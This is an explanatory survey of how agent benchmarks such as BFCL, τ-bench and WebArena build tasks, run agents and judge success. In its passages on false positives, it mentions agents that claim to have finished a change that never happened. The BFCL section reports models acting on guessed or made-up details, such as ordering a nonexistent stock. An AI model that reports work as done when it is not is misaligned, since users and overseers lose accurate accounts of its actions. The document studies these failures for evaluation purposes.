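# Benchmarks for tool-calling and web agents: what BFCL, GAIA, WebArena, VisualWebArena and similar tests measure and how they judge success

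## What an agent benchmark consists of

A benchmark for AI agents consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment in which to attempt them, and a program that marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it stops. An action might be a query to a company database, a click on a web page or a keystroke in a spreadsheet. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models, and developers use them to check whether a change made their agent better or worse.

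Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes earlier tests of language models as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. Such a test needs only a list of questions and a list of answers. An agent changes things as it works, and an early mistake carries forward into later steps. Testers therefore need a working copy of whatever the agent might change, and a way to find out what it did change.

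### One errand, from instruction to score

Suppose a customer of an online shop tells an agent, "Change the delivery address on my latest order to 12 Mill Lane, Leeds." To turn this into a benchmark task, someone has to supply much more than the instruction.

The agent first needs an environment, which is a website or a set of software functions with data behind it. For this errand, the environment is a shop, and its data must include a customer account and an order that has not shipped yet. BrowserGym, a framework for running several web benchmarks through one interface, gives every task a setup function that prepares the environment. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), the function typically logs in, creates any records the task needs, opens the starting page and returns the instruction.

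Many benchmarks run copies of websites on the testers' own machines. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *WebArena* because live sites block bots with CAPTCHAs and change their content without warning, which makes it hard to compare agents tested months apart. A private copy also lets the testers restore the database between runs, so that the next agent to attempt the errand doesn't find Mill Lane already on the order.

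The model itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that connects it to the environment. The harness writes the prompt, lists the available actions, passes each observation to the model, carries out the action the model picks, and keeps some memory of earlier steps. It also ends the run after a set number of steps. BrowserGym suggests a limit of 30 for WebArena tasks, while Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, allow 50 browser actions. (Engineers also use the term "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the whole test, records the steps and adds up the results. That is a separate thing.)

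Once the run starts, the agent opens the account page, clicks "My orders", picks the top order, clicks "Edit address", types the new address and clicks "Save". If it tries to click a button hidden behind a menu, BrowserGym returns the error message with the next observation, and the agent can try something else. The full record of what the agent saw, did and wrote is the trajectory. This trajectory ends with a message to the customer: "I have changed the address."

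But the customer wanted a record changed in the shop's database, and that may not have happened even if the agent's message says it did. The final state is the condition of the database when the agent stops. Anthropic uses flight booking to show the difference between the message and the final state. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

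The checker marks the run as a pass or a failure. For this errand, it could be a database query that fetches the latest order and compares its address with the reference answer, which is the address recorded in the benchmark as correct. The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent passes. Because a model can behave differently each time, testers may also repeat every task and report pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has a chance of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row.

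WebArena (Zhou et al.) defines an environment as ⟨S, A, O, T⟩, where S is the set of states the websites can be in, A the set of actions, O the set of observations, and T the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the chosen action. For a run of n steps, the checker is a function r(a₁…aₙ, s₁…sₙ) that computes a reward from the actions and states. Much of the difference between benchmarks is in which of these inputs the checker uses.

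### How an agent acts and what it sees

Some environments have no web page at all. The agent works through functions that the shop's engineers have made available, and it asks for one by writing a function call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its arguments. A common format is JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled data. For the errand, a call might look like this:

```json
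{
  "name": "update_delivery_address",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "W1043",
    "street": "12 Mill Lane",
    "city": "Leeds"
  }
}
```

The prompt lists the functions, the arguments each one takes and the type of each argument (text, number, date). The model only writes the function call. The harness runs the function and returns the result, such as a confirmation or an error like "order already shipped", and the loop continues. A model can fail by choosing the wrong function, breaking the format, filling in the wrong order number, or calling a function when none fits the user's request.

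On a website, the agent clicks and types as a person would, so the harness has to show it the page in some form. One option is the page's HTML, the source code from which the browser builds what a person sees. HTML is detailed, but Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues say it can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments that models read).

The accessibility tree is more compact, though it too can exceed 100,000 tokens. It is a text description of the page's elements, made for assistive software such as screen readers, and it gives each element's role, text and a few properties. A button that takes up several lines of HTML might shrink to `[214] button "Save address"`. The harness adds the number as an identifier, and the agent presses the button by writing `click [214]`. Zhou and colleagues point out that numbering the elements reduces finding the right one to choosing from a list.

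A screenshot shows details that the text leaves out, such as colours, the content of pictures and whether one element covers another. An agent working from a screenshot may have to give the coordinates of the point to click. Some harnesses avoid this by drawing numbered boxes over the screenshot, a technique called Set-of-Marks, so that the agent can give a box's number instead. Many agents get both a screenshot and an accessibility tree.

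Whether extracted text or screenshots work better depends on the page. While building a browser product, Anthropic found it more efficient to extract the text when Claude had to summarise a Wikipedia article, and to take screenshots when Claude had to find a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page structure uses many tokens.

### What a checker can inspect

The narrowest checkers examine only the text of a function call, as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) does for much of its test set. Its checker parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name, arguments and values, and compares the result with a reference call. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses BFCL to test tool use, this method allows differences in argument order and formatting but is strict about types. In the example above, a correct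 call would still pass if it put the city before the street, but it would fail if it gave the order number as a number, because the function expects text.

Other tasks require the agent to find information, so the checker can look at its final answer. If the customer asks when the order will arrive and the reference answer is "3 May", a strict checker accepts only that exact string, while a looser one accepts any reply that contains it. To accept "the third of May" too, benchmark designers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Answer checks can also cover unachievable tasks, where the right response is to say that the task is impossible. For example, one WebArena task is to find the shop's contact number, which the site does not provide.

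For tasks that change something, the checker can inspect the final state. WebArena (Zhou et al.) does this in two steps. A locator fetches the relevant content, and then a comparison tests it. The locator can be a database query, a call to the website's API, or a line of JavaScript that selects a page element. For desktop tasks, a script can open the saved file or read the application's settings.

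The broadest evaluations examine the whole trajectory. Kerboua and colleagues give each task a rubric, a short list of human-written criteria, some about actions and some about outcomes. A rubric for the address errand might require that the agent opened the latest order and that the order now has the new address. Programs can check some such criteria against the database or the list of visited pages, and an LLM judge reads the trajectory to assess the rest.

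Benchmark designers choose what to check and, separately, who or what checks it. Anthropic compares three kinds of grader: code, LLM judges and human experts. Code is fast and cheap and gives reproducible verdicts, but it tends to reject valid answers in a form its author did not expect. LLM judges handle varied answers better, but they cost more, can give different verdicts from one run to the next, and need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. A single task can combine several graders, and many benchmarks count it as a success only if every check passes.

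### Why designers moved to checking outcomes

Another way to grade the errand is to record a person doing it and compare the agent's actions with the recording. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of more than 2,000 human demonstrations on 137 real websites, is the best-known web dataset of this type. This method needs only saved copies of the pages, so nobody has to keep a working shop website running.

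Many routes lead to the same goal. The person in the recording may have gone through "My orders", but an agent could search for the order number or follow a link from the account settings. Each route changes the same database record, yet the agent's actions differ from the recording from the first click. Zhou and colleagues make this argument against comparing the surface form of action sequences. They also object to saved pages because an agent can visit only those that someone stored when collecting the data, so it can't explore freely.

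A checker that tests the outcome accepts any sequence of actions that works. But it needs a working environment, and someone has to write the checking code for the tasks. For WebArena, three authors proficient in JavaScript wrote the programs that check navigation and changes to the sites.

Comparing actions still makes sense for some tasks. When a request has only one sensible function call, checking the call is easy and nearly equivalent to checking its effect. Actions also matter when an instruction prescribes a method. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, note that an outcome-only check would then give credit for an equivalent product made in another way. Rubrics that cover both actions and outcomes are one way to catch this.

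### Wrong verdicts, and what a score belongs to

A checker can pass a run that failed the task or fail a run that completed it. The second error is called a false negative. Dong and colleagues found one in a WebArena task that asked the agent to list which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the checker marked the run as failed.

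A false positive is a run that the checker passed even though the agent did not do the task. For example, an agent might type the new address into the form, never click "Save", and report that the job is done. A checker that reads only the final message would pass this run, and the parcel would go to the old address. Checking the database can show that a change took effect when a message or a confirmation page cannot.

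Dong and colleagues treat broken tasks separately from both kinds of error. If the shop's server is down, or the order in the instruction does not exist, the agent fails the task, but the failure is not evidence about the agent.

A benchmark score describes a model and its harness together, though people often quote it as a property of the model. Anthropic states that an evaluation of "an agent" is an evaluation of the model and the harness working together. Dong and colleagues write that the same model can look competent in one harness and helpless in another, because the harnesses offer different actions and different views of the screen.

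A single instruction in the prompt can change a model's results. Zhou and colleagues at first told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to stop if it believed a task was impossible. When they removed that instruction, the same model completed more of the achievable tasks and recognised fewer of the unachievable ones.

Kerboua and colleagues point out that agents with the same step limit still differ in how many tokens they use, which tools they have and how often they look at the page. They therefore report results for combinations of model and harness, and warn that a difference between two combinations generally cannot be attributed to the model or the harness alone.

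The description should also include the checker, because two testers using different checkers could give the same trajectory different marks. For example, the reply "the third of May" fails an exact comparison with a differently worded reference answer but passes under a competent LLM judge. A success rate therefore applies only to a model in a particular harness, under a particular checker, on one version of the tasks.

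The eight benchmarks below date from 2023 to 2026 and combine these parts in different ways. The BFCL task count is for its third version, which has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones according to *LoopTool* (2025), a paper on training models to call tools.

| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Environment | What the checker inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 2024 (paper 2025) | 4,951 | Function descriptions, with working back-end systems for some tasks | The structure of the call, the result of running it, or the state of the system afterwards |
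| τ-bench | 2024 | 165 | Shop and airline databases, written policies and a simulated customer | Mainly the final state of the database |
| GAIA | 2023 | 466 | The open web and attached files | A short final answer |
| WebArena | 2023 | 812 | Self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service | The final answer, the page address, or page and database contents |
| VisualWebArena | 2024 | 910 | Three self-hosted sites with many images | As in WebArena, with added checks on images |
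| OSWorld | 2024 | 369 | A desktop computer running as a virtual machine | Files, settings and application state at the end |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2025 | 300 | Live public websites | The trajectory |
| WebArena-Pro | 2026 | 300 | 20 self-hosted web applications | A rubric covering actions and outcomes |

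## BFCL: checking function calls by their structure and their effects

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures whether a language model can turn a request into the right function call. It comes from Gorilla, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that trains and tests models on tool use. Most of its tasks don't include a working tool, so the checker only compares the model's written call with a reference.

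In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose to check calls by their structure because this method can scale to thousands of functions. Running every function would require a working copy of every service, while a structural check needs only the function's description and a list of acceptable arguments. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee every acceptable way of writing each call. Later versions of the benchmark added conversations with working services, where the checker looks at what the calls did.

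### Four versions and their tasks

A copy of the project's README in G-REPA's *bfcl_eval* repository gives the release dates. Version 1 appeared on 26 February 2024 with expert-curated tasks, 2,000 of them according to *APIGen* (2024), a paper on generating training data for tool use. Version 2, in August 2024, added tasks called "live" because companies and individual users contributed the requests; the checker doesn't run the functions. Version 3 followed in September 2024 with multi-turn conversations, and version 4 on 17 July 2025 with web search, memory and tests of sensitivity to prompt format.

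EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, part of the documentation for an open-source testing library, counts 5,106 tasks in version 4, not including the format tests:

| Group | Added in | Categories | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live, single-turn | Version 1 | Simple (400 Python, 100 Java, 50 JavaScript), multiple (200), parallel (200), parallel multiple (200) | 1,150 |
| Live, single-turn | Version 2 | Simple (258), multiple (1,053), parallel (16), parallel multiple (24) | 1,351 |
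| Relevance | Versions 1 and 2 | Irrelevance (240), live irrelevance (884), live relevance (16) | 1,140 |
| Multi-turn | Version 3 | Base, missing function, missing parameter, long context (200 each) | 800 |
| Web search | Version 4 | With and without text snippets (100 each) | 200 |
| Memory | Version 4 | Three kinds of storage (155 each) | 465 |

Task counts for the same version of BFCL can differ. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* page lists 4,441 tasks for version 3, while *LoopTool* gives 4,951. EvalScope's list leaves out the tasks whose function calls the checker formerly executed, which probably explains 310 of the missing 510. The other 200 are multi-turn tasks, probably from a fifth category that combined several difficulties.

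The maintainers still update the software. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the newest release as of September 2026 was 2026.3.23, which still ran the version 4 tasks. Salesforce and the Berkeley group have also built BFCL Audio, which extends the benchmark to audio.

### Checking the structure of a call

One of the simplest tasks asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5 units. The model gets the description of one function, `calculate_triangle_area`. It requires two integers, `base` and `height`, and takes an optional text argument, `unit`, which defaults to "units". EvalScope reproduces the reference:

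```json
{"calculate_triangle_area": {
  "base": [10], "height": [5], "unit": ["units", ""]}}
```

Each argument has a list of accepted values. The empty text in the last list means that the model may leave `unit` out.

The checker goes through the model's output in this order:

1. It parses the output into an abstract syntax tree. Output that doesn't parse fails.
2. It compares the function's name with the name in the reference.
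3. It confirms that every required argument is there and that the model hasn't invented any.
4. It compares the type of each value with the type in the function's description.
5. It looks for each value in the list of accepted values.

The call `calculate_triangle_area(height=5, base=10)` passes, since the order of named arguments doesn't matter. The call `calculate_triangle_area(base="10", height=5)` fails at step 4, because the quotation marks turn the number into text. That seems fair, since halving the text "10" in a Python function would cause an error.

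A harder case is `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5, unit="unit")`. The call fails at step 5 because "unit" isn't on the list, even though the numbers are right and few people would object to the singular. ("Units" would pass, because the checker ignores capital letters, spaces and some punctuation in text values.) False negatives like this come from an incomplete list and are fixed by adding the missing value.

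The maintainers have made many such repairs. Gorilla's release notes for an early version of the software list fixes to the accepted answers for parallel calls. *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025), Gorilla's notes for January 2025, records corrections to argument types and to an accepted answer that misspelled "region" as "reigion".

BFCL classes the triangle task as "simple" because the model is given one function and has to write one call. In a "multiple" task, the model is given several functions and has to pick the right one. In a "parallel" task, one request needs several calls, such as the weather in two cities. A "parallel multiple" task requires both choosing among functions and making several calls. The checker accepts parallel calls in any order, but all of them have to be right. Some of these categories are very small. The live parallel category has 16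 tasks, so each task changes its score by more than six percentage points.

*Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact data formats for agents, calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses because BFCL's matcher is deterministic and needs no LLM judge.

A deterministic checker can still receive bad input, because the software that serves the model must first recognise function calls in the model's raw text. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) documents a set-up in which that software recognised no calls in any of 200 cases. According to Liu and Han's summary of the work, changing only this software layer raised one model's score from 0.00 to 0.96 on BFCL version 4. When a BFCL score is very low, the first thing to check is therefore whether the serving software recognised the model's calls.

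*Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), a paper on an IBM model, questioned how BFCL's Java and JavaScript categories test language-specific conventions, such as how a program creates an object. The maintainers later reworded the questions in both categories to make them clearer.

### Running the call instead

Version 1 also had tasks where the checker executed the call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page, from a UK government collection of AI tests, shows one. A player has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model should call `calc_binomial_probability` with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6, and the result has to match the reference exactly. (The chance is about 0.13%.)

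Checking a call by running it allows for differences in notation that don't change the result, but it requires a working function. Tasks that used real web services also required access keys, and their recorded results could go out of date. Gorilla's January 2025 release notes include an update to the reference answers for web services and a change that skips the executable tasks when the tester has no keys. EvalScope's lists for versions 3 and 4 no longer contain executable tasks.

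### When no function fits

A model that always calls a function could do well on every task described so far. BFCL therefore also includes requests that none of the available functions can fulfill. In one, the user again wants the area of a triangle, but the only available function is `determine_body_mass_index`, which takes a weight and a height. The model should make no call, but it might mistakenly pass the triangle's height to this function.

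Version 4 has 1,124 tasks of this kind, but only 16 that test for the opposite mistake, not calling a suitable function when one exists.

The check here is much cruder than the syntax-tree comparison because it looks only for the absence of a call. According to a comment in the version of the checker adapted by Llama Stack, a toolkit for building AI applications, output counts as "no call" if it contains no call or doesn't parse. A model that writes a garbled call to the wrong function therefore passes. So does a model that writes nothing, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out.

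Irrelevance scores are hard to interpret on their own for this reason. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested a small model before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples). A version trained on uncleaned data lost 57 points on non-live calls but gained 7 points on non-live irrelevance. Training on cleaned data instead raised the multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on non-live requests and from 81.1% to 74.4% on live ones.

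### Conversations with simulated services

The multi-turn tasks give the model working tools. BFCL simulates a file system, a car, a stock-trading account, a travel agency and several other services, with 160 functions in total. Liu and Han classify 59 of the functions as changing something, 94 as only reading, and 7 as logging in or out.

In one driving scenario, the user first asks how many litres are in 60 gallons. The user then asks the model to add 20 gallons of fuel and start the car, which takes four steps: engage the parking brake, lock the doors, press the brake pedal and start the engine. Finally, the user asks for the tyre pressure and, if it is below 33, the nearest repair shop. The user's messages come from a fixed script, and the benchmark lists the expected calls for each turn.

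The checker keeps two copies of the simulated world. It runs the model's calls in one and the reference calls in the other, and compares the copies after every turn. If the doors are locked in the reference copy and unlocked in the model's copy, the model fails the task.

This comparison can't cover the first request. Converting gallons to litres leaves the car exactly as it was, so a model that called some other read-only function would end in the same state. The checker therefore also compares what the calls returned. Writing S for the state after a turn and R for the set of results obtained during it, a model passes turn t if

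Sₜ(model) = Sₜ(reference), and Rₜ(reference) ⊆ R₁(model) ∪ … ∪ Rₜ(model).

The model's calls must leave the simulated environment in the same state as the reference calls, and the results the model has received so far must include everything the reference calls returned. The model is not penalized for extra lookups. The task fails immediately if the model makes no call on a turn where the reference has one.

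A task counts as passed only if every turn passes. If a model gets each turn right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would pass about 59% of five-turn conversations.

Three of the four categories modify the base conversations. In the missing-parameter version of the driving scenario, the user asks for "some gallons" in litres and doesn't give the number, 60, until the next turn. In a missing-function task, the request is complete, but the benchmark withholds a function the model needs until the next turn. Long-context tasks surround the relevant facts with a lot of other data. The user's messages are almost exactly as long as in the base tasks, so the extra data comes mainly from what the functions return. When Liu and Han ran one open model with a 32,000-token limit, 38 of the 200 long-context tasks exceeded the limit and counted as failures.

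### What a clarifying question earns

If the user asks to convert "some gallons", BFCL's task definition requires the model to ask how many, or follow up in some other way, without calling a function. But the user's messages are scripted, so the missing number arrives on the next turn whether or not the model asked for it. τ-bench instead uses a simulated customer who can answer questions.

The reference for the incomplete turn is an empty list of calls, and the checker skips any turn whose reference is empty. Liu and Han found in the project's code history that the maintainers merged a check for these turns on 31 October 2024 and removed it on 8 November. The maintainers explained that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. In September 2026 the checker still skipped these turns.

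These rules can produce odd verdicts. In one task, the user orders 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, then names Apple (AAPL) in the next scripted turn. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 asked which stock the user meant, placed the order after getting the answer, and passed. With an added instruction to act without asking, it ordered a made-up stock, "PROM". The trading service rejected that order, so nothing changed, and the model passed again. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B guessed AAPL and bought the right shares. When the user then named Apple, the model had nothing left to do, so it made no call and failed under the rule about silence.

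Each incomplete task in BFCL has a complete version among the base tasks, and Liu and Han used these pairs to measure the decision that BFCL leaves out. They selected 223 pairs in which the relevant turn calls for a change, such as placing an order or moving a file. A model should attempt the change when the request is complete and hold back when something is missing. Decision accuracy is the average of how often it does each correctly, so a model that always acts or always asks would score 50%.

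| Model | Official BFCL score on the incomplete tasks | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when something is missing | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
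| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

The model that is best at deciding when to act ranks sixth of seven on the official score. The exact order means little, because each model had one run per task and the top six are within five points of each other, with overlapping error ranges. But the table does show that the official score doesn't track how well a model decides when to act.

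Liu and Han then changed the prompt to tell gpt-5.4 to act immediately and not to ask questions or refuse. Its official score rose by at most 16 points on the two incomplete categories and by 23.5 points on the complete twins. Its decision accuracy barely changed (+1.1 points, with a range from −2.5 to +4.8), because it acted more often whether or not it had the information it needed. They gave gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, the opposite instruction, to ask before changing anything if information was missing. Its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its official score fell in three of the four categories.

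Asking questions accounts for only part of gpt-5.4's lost points. Among tasks where a model correctly made no call on the incomplete turn but still failed, half failed because of a mistake on a later turn, and 28% had already failed before the incomplete turn. Another 18% failed because the model wrote a message and made no call on a later turn where the reference had one. The added prompt forbade questions and refusals and urged the model to carry on, so the result doesn't show which of the three instructions raised the score. In a little over half of the tasks that changed from fail to pass, the model stopped partway through without the added prompt but kept going with it.

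A wrong guess can also be impossible to undo in these simulations. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their own errors, describes a run in which the user wanted a stock added to a watchlist but the model placed an order. The trading service can cancel an order but not remove it, and its order counter only goes up, so the model could not return the state to the reference. Failing the run is defensible because the user never asked for an order, but the checker gives the same mark whether or not the model cancels it.

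### Correct runs that fail, and wrong reference answers

In practice, comparing returned results partly restricts how the model can complete a task, even though comparing states is meant to leave that choice open.

*Forethought* (2026), which presents a system for tool-calling agents, gives examples from a manual review of failed runs. In one, the user wanted to find a recent support ticket. The reference fetches ticket 1, but the agent listed all of the user's tickets, including that one. In another, the agent moved into a folder and searched there, while the reference searches the folder from outside. In both runs, the agent found what the user wanted but failed because its function calls returned different results from those in the reference.

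Some of the review's other examples are less convincing. One agent failed after checking its login status before posting a tweet. The rule allows extra calls that only read data, as a status check does, so the failure probably had another cause, such as the text of the tweet. Another agent logged in before booking a flight, which the review counts as a necessary step missing from the reference. But the user had already supplied an access token, so the login may not have been necessary. Three annotators spent about 89 hours on the review. They applied it to every system in the comparison, but the paper doesn't claim that they were independent of the system's development, and nobody has audited their labels.

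Formatting causes false negatives here too. Liu and Han found that a model failed because it reported a tyre pressure of "32.0 PSI" where the reference has "32 PSI".

Other failures come from references that are wrong. Liu and Han confirmed 31 defective tasks by hand. Most were among the 151 tasks that all the strong models failed, and a few came from a separate check of 100 tasks. One reference has a credit card's expiry year off by one, and another sets a priority of 4 where the user asked for 5. In a third, the user asks for a tweet naming the two files in a folder, and the reference tweet includes a dozen more that don't exist. Because the four categories share scenarios, one mistake can affect several of them, and the defect in scenario 4 affects all four.

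Thirty-one out of 800 is just under 4%, but the true figure is probably higher because the search started from tasks that strong models failed. It would miss a wrong reference that some model happened to reproduce. Liu and Han also cite a 2026 audit by Bhat and colleagues, which covered BFCL version 4 and three other tool-calling leaderboards. The scoring programs and human reviewers disagreed on 18.5% of verdicts, mostly because of brittle state comparison and wrong labels.

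The maintainers have revised this data before. Gorilla's January 2025 notes list a seven-part "dataset revamp" of the live and multi-turn tasks, along with fixes to function descriptions and reference answers. The errors Liu and Han found are still present in the 2026 release.

### Version 4: search, memory and format

Version 4 moves further from single calls with web-search tasks that require the model to chain several lookups. In one task, the model has to name the person who, in April 2025, was the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It has to identify the tea (Da Hong Pao), then the country (China), then the person. The checker looks for the recorded answer in the model's final reply.

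In half of the search tasks, the results come without text snippets, so the model has to open the pages to see what they contain. The searches go through a commercial service, SerpAPI, though Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page explains how to substitute another. These tasks are less reproducible than the earlier ones because search results change over time and between providers.

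In the memory tasks, the model answers questions about facts from earlier conversations that are no longer in the prompt. It has to retrieve them from a store it filled itself. BFCL repeats the same 155 questions with three kinds of store: labelled entries, a database searched by similarity of meaning, and a running summary in plain text.

The format-sensitivity tests repeat single-turn questions but vary how the prompt presents the functions and which notation the model must use for its call. A model that depends on one familiar layout will lose accuracy. These tests don't count towards the overall score.

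For the rest, version 4 uses these weights:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance

The agentic category, which covers web search and memory, has 665 tasks. These are about 13% of the total but count for 40% of the overall score. A ten-point gain on multi-turn tasks raises the overall score by three points, while the same gain on non-live calls raises it by one.

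An overall score also requires a complete run, because Gorilla's software counts any skipped category as zero in the summary scores. *Small agents should know what their tools do* left out web search and memory, so it gives no overall score.

The weighting favours the tasks on which models' scores still differ. Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on one-off requests but struggled when they had to remember context, manage long conversations or decide when not to act. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes the same split in version 4, where a model can score near the maximum on non-live calls and still fail the multi-turn tasks. The small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* scored 95.5% on simple Python calls before fine-tuning and 21.9% on multi-turn tasks.

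Multi-turn scores don't closely track general ability. In Liu and Han's runs from May and June 2026, gpt-5.4 passed 34.0% of the 800 multi-turn tasks. It ranked fourth among the eight models they ran on all four categories, behind open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that the smaller models are better agents, given how the benchmark treats questions, silence and alternative routes.

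### Public answers and drifting copies

BFCL's questions and reference answers are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. The checker can't detect whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. The project's README lists metrics for this kind of contamination as planned work.

The share-order task shows how hard it is to establish contamination from a model's behaviour. Several models guessed AAPL before the user had named a company, and AAPL is the stock symbol that appears most often in BFCL's reference answers. But Apple is one of the world's best-known companies, so a model that had never seen the test might well guess it too. Liu and Han explicitly avoid claiming that any model was trained on the test data.

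Copies of the public data also don't always receive the corrections. Inspect Evals took its BFCL tasks from a copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face until February 2026, when it switched to the official source because nobody had kept the copy up to date. Two testers can therefore use different reference answers and both report a score on "BFCL version 3". The software release number, such as 2026.3.23, identifies the test more precisely than the version number.

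## τ-bench: comparing the database after a conversation

In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a second language model plays the customer and replies to what the agent writes, whereas BFCL uses a scripted user. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024.

The agent works for a shop or an airline. It gets functions that read or change the company's database and a written policy it has to follow. The customer gets instructions that give a name, a goal, some known facts and a way of behaving. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

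According to *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the benchmark's second version, the retail domain has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline domain has 50 tasks, with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The policies are several pages long. In retail, the agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. Before changing anything, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes".

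### A booking and the rule that judges it

In one airline task, a customer called Sophia Silva wants a one-way ticket from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May. She wants the same flight she took on 10 May, but she doesn't know its number. If two seats cost no more than $500, Kevin Smith will come too; otherwise she will travel alone. She wants no insurance, has no bags, and will pay only with one of her travel certificates.

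The reference answer for a task like this is a list of actions on the database. The checker runs them on a fresh copy and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. Some tasks also list information the customer needs, and the checker searches the agent's messages for that text. Writing D for the whole database at the end, a run passes if

D(agent) = D(reference), and every required piece of text appears in the agent's messages.

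There is no partial credit. BFCL compares states after every turn, but τ-bench compares them only once, at the end.

To book Sophia's flight, the agent has to look up her account, find the 10 May reservation and check the fare. It might also open three of her older reservations or search for flights on 27 May. These extra lookups waste time but don't change the database, so the run can still pass.

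Suppose the agent books two seats, notices that the total is over $500, cancels, and books one seat. Sophia has the right ticket, but the database also contains a cancelled reservation that the reference copy lacks, so the run fails. The run would also fail if the agent added insurance.

Comparing the whole database catches side effects that nobody thought to check for, such as a change to another customer's booking. But it works properly only if each task has exactly one acceptable end state. It also can't detect a policy breach that doesn't change the data. An agent that books the right seat without first asking the customer to confirm ends with the same database as one that asked.

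*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) estimated how much an extra or missing write affects an agent's chance of passing, relative to an extra or missing lookup. It compared the number of writes and lookups in each run with those in a successful reference run, then fitted a regression to the results. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each mismatched write cut the odds of passing by 96%, and each mismatched lookup cut them by 19%. A 75% chance of passing would therefore fall to about 11% after one mismatched write and to about 71% after one mismatched lookup. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, the reductions were 65% and 1%, the latter indistinguishable from zero.

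The checker examines only the database and the agent's messages, so a redundant lookup could hardly make a run fail by itself. Cuadron and colleagues conclude from their regression that agents fail mainly at the steps that change something. That may be true, but the result reflects the success rule at least as much as the agents' behavior.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a refund correctly on Monday may get the same refund wrong on Tuesday, partly because the simulated customer words things differently from one run to the next. To measure this, τ-bench's designers introduced pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts.)

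To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k), averaged over all tasks,

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. There are C(4,2) = 6 ways to pick two runs, and both runs succeeded in C(3,2) = 3 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Squaring the observed 75% would give 56%, which is too high because it allows the same successful run to be picked twice. The estimate of pass^4 is zero, since one of the four runs failed.

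Sierra's *tau-bench* repository lists results from 2024, when the benchmark was new:

| Model and domain | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), retail | 69.2% | 57.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, retail | 60.4% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, airline | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 69.2% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 23% of tasks four times in a row (0.692⁴). It passed 46.2%, because it passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A pass^k score that falls as k rises therefore shows inconsistency, but tasks that an agent always fails lower pass^1 and pass^4 equally, and some of those tasks turned out to be faulty.

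### The agent that does nothing

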